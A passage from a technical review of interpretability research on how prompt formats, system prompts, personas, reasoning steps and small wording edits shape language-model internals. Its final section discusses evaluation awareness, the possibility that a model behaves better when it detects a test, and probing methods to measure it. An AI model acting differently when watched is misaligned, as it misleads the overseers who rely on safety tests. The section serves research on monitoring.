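In every model, instruction heads help more with examples than example heads help with instructions (0.29 versus 0.18 in the first row). Davidson and colleagues infer that models follow instructions partly through heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, and that the main example heads are less useful for instructions.

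But the top heads have larger effects on example prompts in general, so it also helps to compare each figure with the effect of the format's own heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, instruction heads have 21% of the effect of example heads on example prompts (0.29 out of 1.39), while example heads have 50% of the effect of instruction heads on instruction prompts. This relative measure reverses the asymmetry in all four models, though only slightly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The accuracy of the mixed vectors still favours instruction heads in most tests, but the individual scores support the explanation only weakly.

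If the two kinds of vector carry different information, adding both should work better than adding either one. It did in three of the four main models, but not in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the standard layer for adding vectors suited the method badly. However, adding two vectors also makes the intervention stronger. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. For some models and tests this worked about as well as adding both, so some of the benefit of combining them comes from strength alone. The doubled vector matched the combination less often when the researchers chose the best layer for each model, or tested vectors in the format they did not come from. The two vectors therefore probably carry some different information, but how much is unclear.

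Training after the initial text-prediction stage affects the two formats differently. In the OLMo 2 family, example vectors worked at every stage, while instruction vectors improved after training on instructions and again after training on human preferences. But instruction vectors taken from the finished OLMo model worked well in its base version. The base model can apparently already use these vectors, and later training makes the model better at producing them from instructions.

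Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about separate mechanisms using a different method in *Causal Head Gating*. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trained the gates while leaving the model unchanged. In one version, they trained the gates to preserve performance with examples while destroying performance with instructions, or the reverse.

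| Turning singular nouns into plurals | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 98% | 98% |
| Gates trained to keep examples and remove instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Gates trained to keep instructions and remove examples | 0% | 21% |

On this task, the gates could remove instruction following with almost no harm to learning from examples. But when they removed learning from examples, accuracy with instructions fell to 21%. The two abilities therefore seem to share some heads that instruction following needs.

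Nam and colleagues also trained ordinary gates ten times for each task from different random starting points. On syntax tasks, no more than 1.5% of heads helped in all ten runs, but about 70% helped in at least one. Evidently, many different sets of heads can support the same task. If two runs on one task can select mostly different heads, a small overlap between formats isn't strong evidence of separate mechanisms. The function-vector procedure tests heads one at a time and probably gives more stable lists, but a useful comparison between formats would still include the overlap between two lists from the same format.

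### Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, added multiple choice to the comparison. They tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B) on seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms, cause and effect, and past tenses. Each concept appeared in three formats: open-ended English examples, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice examples.

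They selected function-vector heads by their causal indirect effect, averaged over all the formats. To find heads that represent a concept in the same way in every format, they used representational similarity analysis, which has three steps:

1. Record a head's output for every prompt and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair. This is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.
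2. Make a second table that has a 1 for each pair of prompts with the same concept and a 0 for every other pair, ignoring format.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two tables. A high value means that the head's outputs group by concept even when the format changes.

Opiełka and colleagues call the summed output of the highest-scoring heads a concept vector. The top 20 heads for the two kinds of vector had little overlap, with 1 shared head in Llama 8B, 0 in Llama 70B, 4 in Qwen 7B and 1 in Qwen 72B. The top 100 lists overlapped proportionally more, sharing between 6 and 39 heads, roughly three to seven times as many as random lists would.

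Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts produced nearly orthogonal function vectors for the same concept. Within one of these question types, the average similarity between vectors in Llama 70B was 0.90, even though most pairs came from different concepts. A multiple-choice antonym vector is therefore much more similar to a multiple-choice translation vector than to an open-ended antonym vector.

Opiełka and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice prompts that list the options without letters and ask for the word itself. The function vectors still grouped by format, which suggests that the grouping doesn't come only from the difference between answering with a letter and answering with a word.

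Three heads in Llama 70B ranked in the top ten for each of the three formats. Within multiple-choice prompts, their outputs grouped by concept. But between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, their outputs for the same concept were again nearly at right angles, so a head can matter in every format without producing the same vector in each.

Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared concept should show up as cosine similarity, and that its absence means the model has no format-independent version that a linear method could read from these heads. That doesn't follow. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a concept part of length 1, with all the different parts at right angles to each other. The similarities are then

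different concepts, same format = (3 × 3) / (3² + 1²) = 0.90

same concept, different formats = (1 × 1) / (3² + 1²) = 0.10

These invented lengths reproduce the pattern in Llama 70B even though the concept part is identical in every format, because the format part is large enough to hide that similarity. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing concepts would show whether something like this happens in the model.

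### What the vectors do when added to a prompt

Steering experiments give more direct evidence that function vectors contain information about format. Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts that mix three examples of one concept with two examples of English-to-French translation. The model usually translates the final word, and the researchers tried to steer it towards the other concept. For the word "salty", they added antonym vectors to Llama 70B and recorded which tokens gained the most probability.

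| Where the antonym vector came from | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| Open-ended French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), which begin French words for "sweet" | "sweet" (+54 points) |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53 points) | "sweet" (+35 points) |

The bracket comes from the multiple-choice prompts, where each answer has the form "(d)", so the function vector evidently transferred this formatting instead of an antonym. French prompts had a substantial effect only in the larger models. Vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French words almost as strongly, so they may carry a general signal to answer in a foreign language.

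Concept vectors gave much more consistent results, but they had almost no effect when the prompt contained only the query. They seem to strengthen a concept the prompt already suggests, but cannot introduce a new one. The heads used to build them also had no notable causal effect in ordinary activation patching. A head can therefore represent a concept consistently in all formats without causing the model to carry out the task.

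Opiełka and colleagues next tested whether patching only within a format had made them miss the concept heads. They averaged each head's output over prompts in one format and patched the average into uninformative prompts in another. The table shows the largest change in the probability of the correct answer from patching any single head in Llama 70B. It also shows how many of the five strongest heads were among the top five function-vector heads.

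| Source | Target | Largest effect | Function-vector heads in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

None of the strongest heads in any row were among the top five concept heads. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function-vector heads are the main causal route in every format. This is convincing for open-ended targets, but the effects for multiple-choice targets are so small that the ranking is weak evidence.

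The most surprising result is that a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct open-ended answer by up to 23 points, even though the function vectors of the two formats are nearly at right angles. This would happen if the two vectors shared a small part that represents the concept, or if later layers responded similarly to the two directions. Part of the effect could also come from removing the head's misleading output on the uninformative prompt, because patching replaces that output instead of adding to it. Patching in the average for a different concept would test this last possibility.

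Timing may contribute to the weak effect on multiple-choice targets. Wong and colleagues found causal evidence that models mark individual options as correct soon after processing them. If the model needs task information at that point, a patch at the last token comes too late. Patching the same heads at the end of each option would test this.

### Heads whose outputs name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more sharing between instructions and examples. (They are not the Yang, Jian and Li who studied option symbols.) Like Wiegreffe and colleagues, they used vocabulary projection, in this case to find the words that each head's output most resembles. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 16 gave "cities" when the task was to name a capital, and "companies" when it was to name a product's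 maker. It gave "cities" for both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". A head in layer 13 gave "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms.

Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. For each of 17 tasks, they made a list of words that describe it, such as "city" and "capital". A head qualifies if, for at least 10% of the prompts in one style, at least one of its ten highest-scoring words is on the task's list. They found similar heads when they used lists written by three other language models.

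On average, 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same for instructions and examples. The researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so this figure doesn't cover cases where a format fails. The criterion is also lenient, since a head can qualify even if it produces no task word in nine out of ten prompts. An instruction such as "The capital city of Japan is" already contains task words, so a head that copies them could qualify. Copying can't explain the shared heads, however, because they must also produce task words for examples, which don't usually contain those words.

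To test whether the heads' outputs have the same effect across prompt styles, Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs over prompts of one style, multiplied them by a scaling factor, and patched them into a bare query such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, did not. The patched outputs recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

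This is good evidence that instructions and examples produce a signal the model can use in the same way, but the scaling factor makes it hard to say how much these heads normally contribute. In a separate test, the researchers activated "Python" heads while the model was writing JavaScript. In the example they show, a factor of 1 changed nothing, a factor of 6 made the model write Python, and a factor of 10 made it repeat the word "Python".

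Lexical heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads, though part of this difference may come from averaging. Yang and colleagues compared the lexical heads for individual tasks with the 20 function-vector heads that had the largest average effect across all tasks. A head that matters a lot for one task and not at all for the others could easily be left out of that top 20. Scoring causal effects separately for each task would make the comparison fairer.

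### Repairing failed prompts

Yang and colleagues also tried to explain why some prompts fail. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the same antonym questions varied by up to a factor of four depending on the prompt. The researchers suggest that a failed prompt activates the lexical heads too weakly, so other influences, such as free association, outweigh the task signal. For example, a model asked who makes the Bluesmobile, a car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, might give the film's title instead of "Dodge".

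Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more lexical heads than prompts it got wrong, and those heads had larger outputs on average. Adding examples also strengthened the heads, and in 14 of 17 tasks accuracy rose as they strengthened. These are correlations, and adding examples changes many other things inside the model.

To test causation, Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model answered incorrectly and replaced the lexical heads' outputs with scaled-up averages of those heads' outputs on successful prompts. The model then answered some of the failed prompts correctly, though the share varied between tasks. More of the later heads that retrieve the answer also produced the correct word, and each raised that word's logit further.

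So weak task signals are a plausible cause of some failures, but a successful repair doesn't prove that the signal was too weak. The model might instead have trouble retrieving a fact, and an unusually strong task signal could compensate. It would help to know whether the averages from successful prompts repair the answer without extra scaling. The test includes only prompts that the model initially gets wrong, so no disturbance can lower its accuracy. Amplifying random heads from the same layers would show how many repairs happen by chance, and amplifying the lexical heads in successful prompts would show how many correct answers the method makes wrong.

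Prompts may also fail because their examples suggest a competing task. In Yang and colleagues' example, "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended task is to name the maker, but North Korea is also the Hwasong-6 missile's country of origin, and the model answers "America". Such prompts activated the heads for "company" less and the heads for "country" more than clear examples did.

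A second experiment used lists of two numbers. The examples "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4" show that the answer is the even number, and the model got 94% of such prompts right. Accuracy fell to 0% with "[2, 5] → 2" and "[4, 3] → 4", but this score counts only the even number as correct, and choosing the first number fits those examples equally well.

The internal evidence here is also hard to interpret, because the heads that supposedly represent "choose the even number" produced words such as "pair", "duo" and "couple", which describe a list of two numbers at least as well as they describe evenness. In both experiments, the researchers measured how active the competing heads were but did not suppress them to see whether the intended answer returned. The results are therefore consistent with competition between tasks, but they do not establish that it causes the errors.

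### How much of the disagreement comes from selecting heads

Each way of selecting heads favours a particular kind of result.

| How researchers select heads | What they tend to find | What they can miss | Main overlap result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect on an uninformative prompt | Heads that supply whatever that prompt lacks | Heads whose work others can replace | Instructions and examples share 4 to 7 of 20 heads |
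| Similar outputs across formats | Heads that respond to the concept in any format | Heads that mix concept and format | Concept heads include 0 to 4 of the top 20 causal heads |
| Outputs that resemble task words | Heads that name the task in either style | Signals that don't correspond to words | Instructions and examples share 73% of lexical heads |

Concept heads are consistent across formats largely because Opiełka and colleagues selected them for consistency. The steering results are a more independent test. Similarly, any head that qualifies as lexical in both styles must produce words from the same list. This guarantees some agreement in what the shared heads produce, but not the observed overlap in heads between styles or the similar effects of their outputs.

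Selecting components by the words they resemble can miss many relevant ones. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested vectors for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some vectors made the model answer correctly more than 90% of the time, even though the words they most resembled were incoherent. Nadaf computed each vector by subtracting the average activations without examples from the average activations with examples, so each vector combines contributions from every component. Individual heads might still be easier to interpret from the words they resemble.

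The same study gives another reason not to rely on cosine similarity. Nadaf took vectors from one template and used them in another, such as from "The opposite of X is" to "antonym(X) =". The best vectors lost less than 10 points of accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B. After Nadaf accounted for the task, the similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in how well they transferred. However, every template named its task in some way, so the vectors may only have reinforced a task the prompt already stated. None of the templates used multiple choice.

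Causal selection uses a different baseline for each format, which can distort the comparison. Shuffled translation examples still show that the answers should be Spanish words, but an irrelevant instruction does not. A head that makes the model answer in Spanish could therefore score high for instructions and low for examples, even if it does the same thing in both. This may explain some of the difference that Davidson and colleagues found.

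Different selection methods don't always disagree, though. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) predicts each head's output from its average behaviour, then selects the heads whose output differs most from the prediction. Vectors built from these heads transferred a task about as accurately as vectors from causally selected heads, and the method needs only one forward pass. Apparently, heads that don't rank highest by causal effect can still make a useful vector.

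Some differences remain after allowing for selection. Heads that Opiełka and colleagues found to be important in all three formats still gave very different outputs for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Patching a single head from either open-ended format also had almost no effect on multiple-choice answers. The evidence for a shared signal is strongest for instructions and examples, where Yang and colleagues could exchange activations with similar results. On some tasks, though, that signal accounts for as little as 10% of performance, so the separate mechanisms that Davidson and colleagues describe could account for much of the rest.

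A fairer comparison would use the same kind of baseline in both formats, such as replacing the instruction or the examples with those from another task. Researchers could then score every head in both formats and compare the overlap between formats with the overlap between two random halves of one format's prompts. If the overlap between formats were nearly as large, the model would be using much the same heads for both.

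That would not show how much of an accuracy gap between two formats passes through these heads. Most of these experiments compare an informative prompt with an uninformative one, so they explain how a model identifies the task at all. To explain a format effect, researchers would have to take questions that the model gets right with examples but wrong with an instruction, and copy the heads' activations between those two runs without amplifying them.

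## System prompts, requests for reasoning and small changes of wording

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message to set the model's role, style or output layout. It leaves the question unchanged, so researchers can compare the model's activations on the same words with and without it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, made this comparison in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They combined 20 short system prompts with 100 general questions and counted how many layers each prompt altered.

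### Measuring how much a layer changes

Usama and Chang compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For one question and one layer, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model with and without the system prompt, and collect the layer's activation vector for each matching token.
2. In each run, subtract the average vector over all tokens from every token's vector.
3. For each run, make a table of the dot products between every pair of tokens.
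4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two tables.

If X and Y are the centred vectors from the two runs, with one row per token, this is equivalent to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens have the same relations to one another in both runs, and lower if the system prompt rearranges them. The researchers averaged it over the questions and counted a layer as altered if the average fell below 0.95. Under identical prompts they measured 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, which puts the threshold about 16 standard deviations lower (the paper gives 300).

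The table shows the average share of altered layers in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Kind of system prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter. | 50.3% |
| Format | Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs. | 44.5% |
| Domain | You are a physics professor at MIT. | 26.2% |
| Safety | Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution. | 7.3% |
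| Minimal | You are a helpful assistant. | 4.9% |

The gap between personas and formatting instructions may not mean much, because two of the four personas, the Shakespearean actor (61.2%) and a Python programmer told to write only code (54.5%), also prescribe a format. The other two, a grumpy old man and a kindergarten teacher, average 42.0%, slightly less than the formatting instructions.

The model matters at least as much as the kind of prompt. Personas altered 81.5% of the layers in LLaMA-3.1-70B but 33.0% in Qwen-2.5-72B. Across all the system prompts, the share ranged from 1 of 28 layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 22 of 32 in OLMo-2-7B, though differences between the models' chat templates may contribute to this variation.

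Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety instructions in every layer but hardly act on them. A probe identified the kind of system prompt with 98% accuracy on average, which supports the first claim. The second claim rests on the high CKA, which is much weaker evidence. Step 2 removes any vector that the system prompt adds equally to every token. Steering often adds just such a vector, so it could change a model's behaviour completely while the CKA of the steered layer stayed at 1. The questions also weaken the evidence, because they covered facts, reasoning and creative writing, and an instruction to refuse harmful requests should change very little when none of the requests are harmful.

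Restrictive safety instructions and the prompt "You have no restrictions" altered each layer by similar amounts, and their layer-by-layer profiles had an average correlation of 0.997. The researchers infer that both use the same computational pathways. But CKA measures the size of a change, not its direction, so two prompts that push activations in opposite directions could have identical profiles.

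### What the patching test shows

CKA and probes only observe the model, so Usama and Chang added an intervention. They gave each model ten requests for Python code under each system prompt, then replaced the activations in five layers with those from a run without a system prompt. They did this for the five layers with the lowest CKA and again for the five with the highest. The outcome was the share of output lines that contained indentation, brackets or programming keywords. A model passed if

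|change from patching the most altered layers| > |change from patching the least altered layers| + 0.01

Sixteen of the 17 models passed. In the three largest, patching the most altered layers changed the share of code-like lines by more than 0.42, while patching the least altered layers changed it by less than 0.03.

This is useful evidence that the altered layers matter, because the test suggests that at least some of the activation shifts caused by a system prompt affect the output. The evidence is strongest for the biggest models, where the effects are large.

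However, the test is easy to pass. The control layers are the ones where the two runs are most alike, so patching them mostly replaces activations with similar ones. That would have little effect even if those layers were essential for following the system prompt.

Layer depth could also produce a difference between the most altered layers and the control layers. Patching every token position in even one layer would have reproduced the run without a system prompt. Patching the control layers had only tiny effects, which suggests that later layers could still read the system prompt's tokens. In that case, the model can recover from a patch in an early layer but has little chance to recover from one near the output. The most altered layers are probably late ones, since CKA drops most steeply in the last few layers in several model families, including Gemma 2 and most Qwen sizes.

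The margin of 0.01 is very small, amounting to two lines out of 200 if ten outputs have 20 lines each. The formula also uses absolute values, so a patch that damages the output counts as much as one that restores the behaviour seen without a system prompt. The outcome concerns only code, so it can show whether a model follows an instruction to write nothing but code, but it is almost no use for studying safety or domain prompts.

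Only SmolLM2-1.7B failed. Usama and Chang attribute this to its small number of altered layers, but Qwen-2.5-1.5B passed with just as few. Averaged over all the system prompts, each model has only one layer below the threshold, so most of its five "most altered" layers don't count as altered.

Passing in 16 models therefore shows that the most altered layers jointly affect how much code a model writes, but not that 44.5% of layers carry the effect of a formatting instruction. To show that, researchers would need to patch layers at similar depths and measure how far each patch moves the output towards the run without the instruction. They would also need to measure outcomes relevant to the instruction, such as whether the answer is valid JSON.

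### Changing one word of a persona

A smaller change to the system prompt allows a more precise intervention. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, from July 2025, changed a single token, for example from "good student" to "bad student", so every other token had an exact counterpart. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with 16 personas and the 14,024 multiple-choice questions in MMLU.

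The personas had very small effects on the answers. Negative ones lowered the probability of the correct letter by an average of only 0.0027 compared with positive ones. For patching, the researchers chose ten pairs of personas and kept only the questions that the model got right with one persona and wrong with the other. They copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed run, then measured

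effect = change in the correct letter's logit − average change in all four letters' logits

The MLPs in layers 1–3 and the attention in layers 9–11 stood out. In the first MLP layer, patching only the persona token had nearly as much effect as patching every position. The effect of patching MLP outputs at that token quickly fell to almost zero in deeper layers. The early MLPs had no direct effect on the logits, so their influence must have passed through later components.

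The researchers propose that early MLPs turn the persona word into a richer representation, which attention heads in the middle layers then use. This is supported by the finding that several heads attended especially strongly to words for race, and that this attention fell when the researchers replaced the MLP outputs with those from a run with a persona such as "good student". A stronger test would change the early MLPs while holding those heads at their original values. If the effect passes through those heads, the answer should stay the same.

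The study also suggests that some personas introduce a bias that harms the model's reasoning, because copying activations from a neutral prompt improved the answers. But the researchers selected questions that the model got right with the neutral prompt and wrong with the persona, which makes an improvement very likely. On questions with the opposite pattern, the same patch would probably make the answers worse. Since personas change probabilities so little, many of the selected questions were probably near ties, where any small disturbance could change the answer.

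### Worked solutions and reasoning steps

Chain-of-thought prompting leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. It can change the answer both by changing the activations before the model writes anything and by adding the steps to the text that the model then processes.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein studied the activations of Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on grade-school maths problems, before the models wrote anything. One prompt contained three examples with step-by-step solutions, while the other contained only the problem. Neither asked the model to reason, so the comparison also includes the general difference between prompts with and without examples.

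The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary and then rebuild the vector from those features. They took the residual stream at the last prompt token in layer 2. For a chosen set of features S, the patched version was

h_patched = the values from the prompt with worked solutions for features in S, and the values from the plain prompt for all others

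They rebuilt the activation from these values, ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer, using up to 1,000 pairs of prompts per condition. In Pythia-2.8B, swapping just two features with the larger of two dictionaries raised the log probability by more than 3.2, making the correct answer about 25 times as likely. In Pythia-70M, the swaps did not reliably raise the log probability and often lowered it.

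In the control, however, randomly chosen features often worked better than the features that differed most between the prompts, with a gain of 4.3 instead of 1.2 in one comparison. Chen and colleagues conclude that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But they describe the random features as a uniform sample from the whole dictionary, and the smaller of the larger model's dictionaries has 10,240 entries. Most entries are inactive for any given prompt, so swapping 20 random ones should usually change very little.

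The gain may therefore come from something other than the swapped features. An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and its errors alone can change the output. Rebuilding the plain prompt's activation without swapping anything would show how much these errors contribute. The researchers also trained a separate dictionary for each prompt, and entries with the same number in the two dictionaries might not represent the same feature. If the swap mixed values from both dictionaries, it would have inserted partly arbitrary information.

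They also found that more activations were close to zero after worked solutions, especially in the larger model. This observed difference between the two prompts doesn't show that sparser activations improve the answer.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied the steps the model writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They compared two prompts that each contained one example, with a step-by-step solution in one prompt and only the answer in the other. This isolates reasoning better than comparing three examples with none, but the study is small, with 32 word problems and one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

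The step-by-step run has many tokens with no counterpart in the direct-answer run, so the researchers patched from many positions into one:

1. Let the model write its reasoning, and store every attention head's output at every token.
2. Copy one head's output from one reasoning token into the direct-answer run, at the position just after "The answer is".
3. Measure how close the next-token probabilities come to those of the step-by-step run.
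4. Repeat for every token and head, and average the results over tokens of the same part of speech, such as nouns or numbers.
5. Select the best three heads for each part of speech and patch all the selected heads together.

Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect. Patching the selected heads together lowered the average divergence between the two sets of probabilities from 0.387 to 0.242, where 0 means identical. Random activations did not produce this improvement, even though the researchers also selected the heads that responded best to them. Activations from a different problem helped, but less than those from the same problem. Some of the transferred information is therefore specific to the problem, and it may include the answer, which the model has often worked out by the end of its reasoning.

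Dura and colleagues then set the selected heads to zero. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 65.63% to 0%, compared with 12.5% when they removed the heads from the random-activation control. The percentages look less decisive as numbers of problems:

| Heads set to zero | Step-by-step example | Direct-answer example | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
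| Selected with real activations | 0 of 32 | 4 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Selected with random activations | 4 of 32 | 2 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Chosen at random | 12 of 32 | 5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

The difference between 0% and 12.5% is four problems. If the two sets of heads were equally damaging, there would still be a one in eight chance that all four problems favoured the same set. The comparison with randomly chosen heads is much clearer, at 0 against 12. But 70–76% of the targeted heads were in the middle layers, while the random heads could come from anywhere in the model, so some of this difference may be due to depth.

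The heads also contribute to tasks other than step-by-step reasoning. Removing them cut the number of correct bare equations, such as "14 + 312 =", from 11 to 3, although these prompts contain no worked example or story. Dura and colleagues describe the heads as supporting several functions, including arithmetic and keeping the example separate from the new problem. Long solutions are also more vulnerable to the removal, because the researchers removed heads at every token the model wrote and one wrong step can spoil the answer. The copying experiment is therefore better evidence than the removal experiment about what the reasoning format changes.

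### Small edits and the gradient bound

Minor edits to a template can change the answer even when they change neither the model's role nor the amount of reasoning. Liu and Chu explain this with the upper bound described earlier, ‖g‖ · ‖d‖, where g is the gradient of the answer's log probability and d is the difference between two prompts' activation vectors. In 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, ‖g‖ generally shrank through the layers while ‖d‖ between equivalent prompts grew, and their product increased overall.

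The actual change is approximately the bound multiplied by the cosine of the angle between g and d. The vectors in Llama3.2-3B have 3,072 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so the actual change could easily be 2% of the bound. In one of the paper's checks, the researchers measured the log probability of a random digit instead of an answer letter, and the bound was higher but the actual change was much smaller.

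The approximation is also doubtful in later layers, because a first-order expansion is reliable only for small differences and d is large there. If the neglected terms are large, the actual change can exceed the supposed bound.

Liu and Chu contrast this growing distance with what happens in ResNet, an image classifier, where images of the same class move closer together through most of the network. But they scaled ResNet's vectors to length one before measuring distances, and not the language models'. Residual stream vectors often get longer as layers add to them, so two vectors can move apart even while the angle between them stays the same. Comparing angles in both kinds of network would be fairer.

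They also measured which edits move the activations furthest:

- Changing the order of many tokens had more effect than shifting a few.
- Typing errors usually had more effect than changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, which in turn had more effect than paraphrases.
- In the smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama3.2 models, replacing a word in the second half of the template had more effect than replacing one in the first half. This difference disappeared in Llama3.2-3B and reversed in Qwen1.5-4B.

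The paper's main text and an appendix contradict each other on whether shifting tokens or replacing words has more effect.

Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore, the average difference in correctness between pairs of templates for the same question, but each family contains only two or three models. The experiment described earlier gives stronger causal evidence, because overwriting one prompt's hidden state with the other's reduced the difference in output.

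### Sentence construction and letter case

An edit can also change the grammar of a sentence while keeping nearly the same words. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) study such edits to political statements that a model has to judge. Their rewrites include passives and cleft sentences. A cleft version of "The state should set rents" would be "It is the state that should set rents". They use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where in the model the change in grammar shifts the judgement.

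Some of their six kinds of rewrite preserve a statement's meaning and others invert it. A component that responds only when the meaning is inverted is probably processing content, while one that responds to a passive with the same meaning is sensitive to form. The distinction is not exact, because a cleft sentence implies a contrast (here, that the state and nobody else should set rents), so a model could reasonably judge it a little differently from the original.

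Letter case is an even more superficial property. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed only the case of the prompt in 13 models, four of which also process images. They put the words of the correct answer in one style and the surrounding text in another, then recorded how much attention the answer received, averaged over all layers and heads. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct include:

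| Case of the correct answer | Change in attention to it | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, in lowercase text | +2.05 points | Rises by 1.85 points |
| Alternating, as in "CoRrEcT" | +2.44 to +2.77 points | Falls by up to 2.88 points |

Other text models showed similar patterns, except for two reasoning models, whose attention and accuracy barely changed. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that models learn during training to treat capitals as a sign of importance. Capitalising only the correct answer gives the model a hint, so their accuracy figures don't show that capitals improve a model's ability. Capitalising a wrong option in the same way would show how strong the hint is.

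The attention figures also need a control for tokenisation. Alternating case usually splits a word into more tokens. If the measure sums the attention to all of them, the total could rise without the model treating the word as more important. The effect appeared with several tokenizers, but most of them probably split such unusual spellings.

Dillitzer and colleagues call part of their work a causal analysis, and it does show that changing the case changes both attention and accuracy. It does not show that attention causes the change in accuracy, because they never set the attention themselves. The other studies all include at least one intervention inside the model:

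| Study | Change to the prompt | Intervention inside the model | What the researchers only observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | System prompt | Patching five layers together | CKA and probe accuracy |
| *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning* | One word of a persona | Patching layers and heads | Differences in answers between personas |
| Chen and colleagues | Worked solutions or none | Swapping learned features | Sparsity of activations |
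| Dura and colleagues | Step-by-step or direct-answer example | Copying heads' outputs and setting heads to zero | Accuracy with each prompt |
| Liu and Chu | Template and small edits | Overwriting one prompt's hidden state | Gradient bound and distances for each kind of edit |
| Huang and colleagues | Sentence construction | Causal tracing | Shifts in political judgements |
| Dillitzer and colleagues | Letter case | None | Attention and accuracy |

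Mediation analysis, which Dillitzer and colleagues leave to future work, could show what role attention plays. An experimenter could capitalise the answer but hold every attention weight at its value for ordinary text, using words with the same number of tokens in both versions. If the gain in accuracy disappeared, it would depend on the extra attention. If it remained, the capitals would affect the answer through the information that the heads copy.

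## When format is mistaken for something else

The studies of system prompts and small edits changed the format on purpose. In other research on a model's internals, the format changes by accident, together with whatever the researchers meant to study. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations encode that a prompt is a test, so they compare questions from multiple-choice benchmarks with ordinary requests from chat logs. The activations differ, but the cause could be the prompts' purpose or their layout. Format is then a confounder, a second cause that varies along with the one under study.

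In this invented example, the numbers are average positions along some direction in the model's activations.

| | Multiple choice | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 5 | 1 |
| Ordinary request | 4 | 0 |

Multiple-choice tests and ordinary chats differ by 5 on average. With only those two groups, a purpose effect of 5 and no layout effect would fit the data as well as a purpose effect of 1 and a layout effect of 4. Collecting more prompts of the same two kinds would not help, but adding the other two groups separates the two effects. Changing only the purpose shifts the average by 1, both in multiple choice (5 − 4) and in chat (1 − 0), while changing only the layout shifts it by 4.

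A study that fills all four cells has a crossed design, which also lets researchers measure whether purpose has a larger effect in one layout than in the other. The formula for this interaction is the same as in mediation analysis.

### Evaluation awareness in a crossed design

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal sign that it is being tested. If a model behaved better under test than in ordinary use, safety tests would be misleading. Developers already look for evaluation awareness inside their models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, meaning that internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model.

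Researchers often look for signs of evaluation awareness using a direction in activation space. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used pairs of prompts, such as a multiple-choice question asking whether the model knows it is being evaluated, answered "Yes" in one prompt and "No" in the other. As in steering, the direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts, and projecting a new prompt's activations onto it gives a score. Researchers usually measure success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

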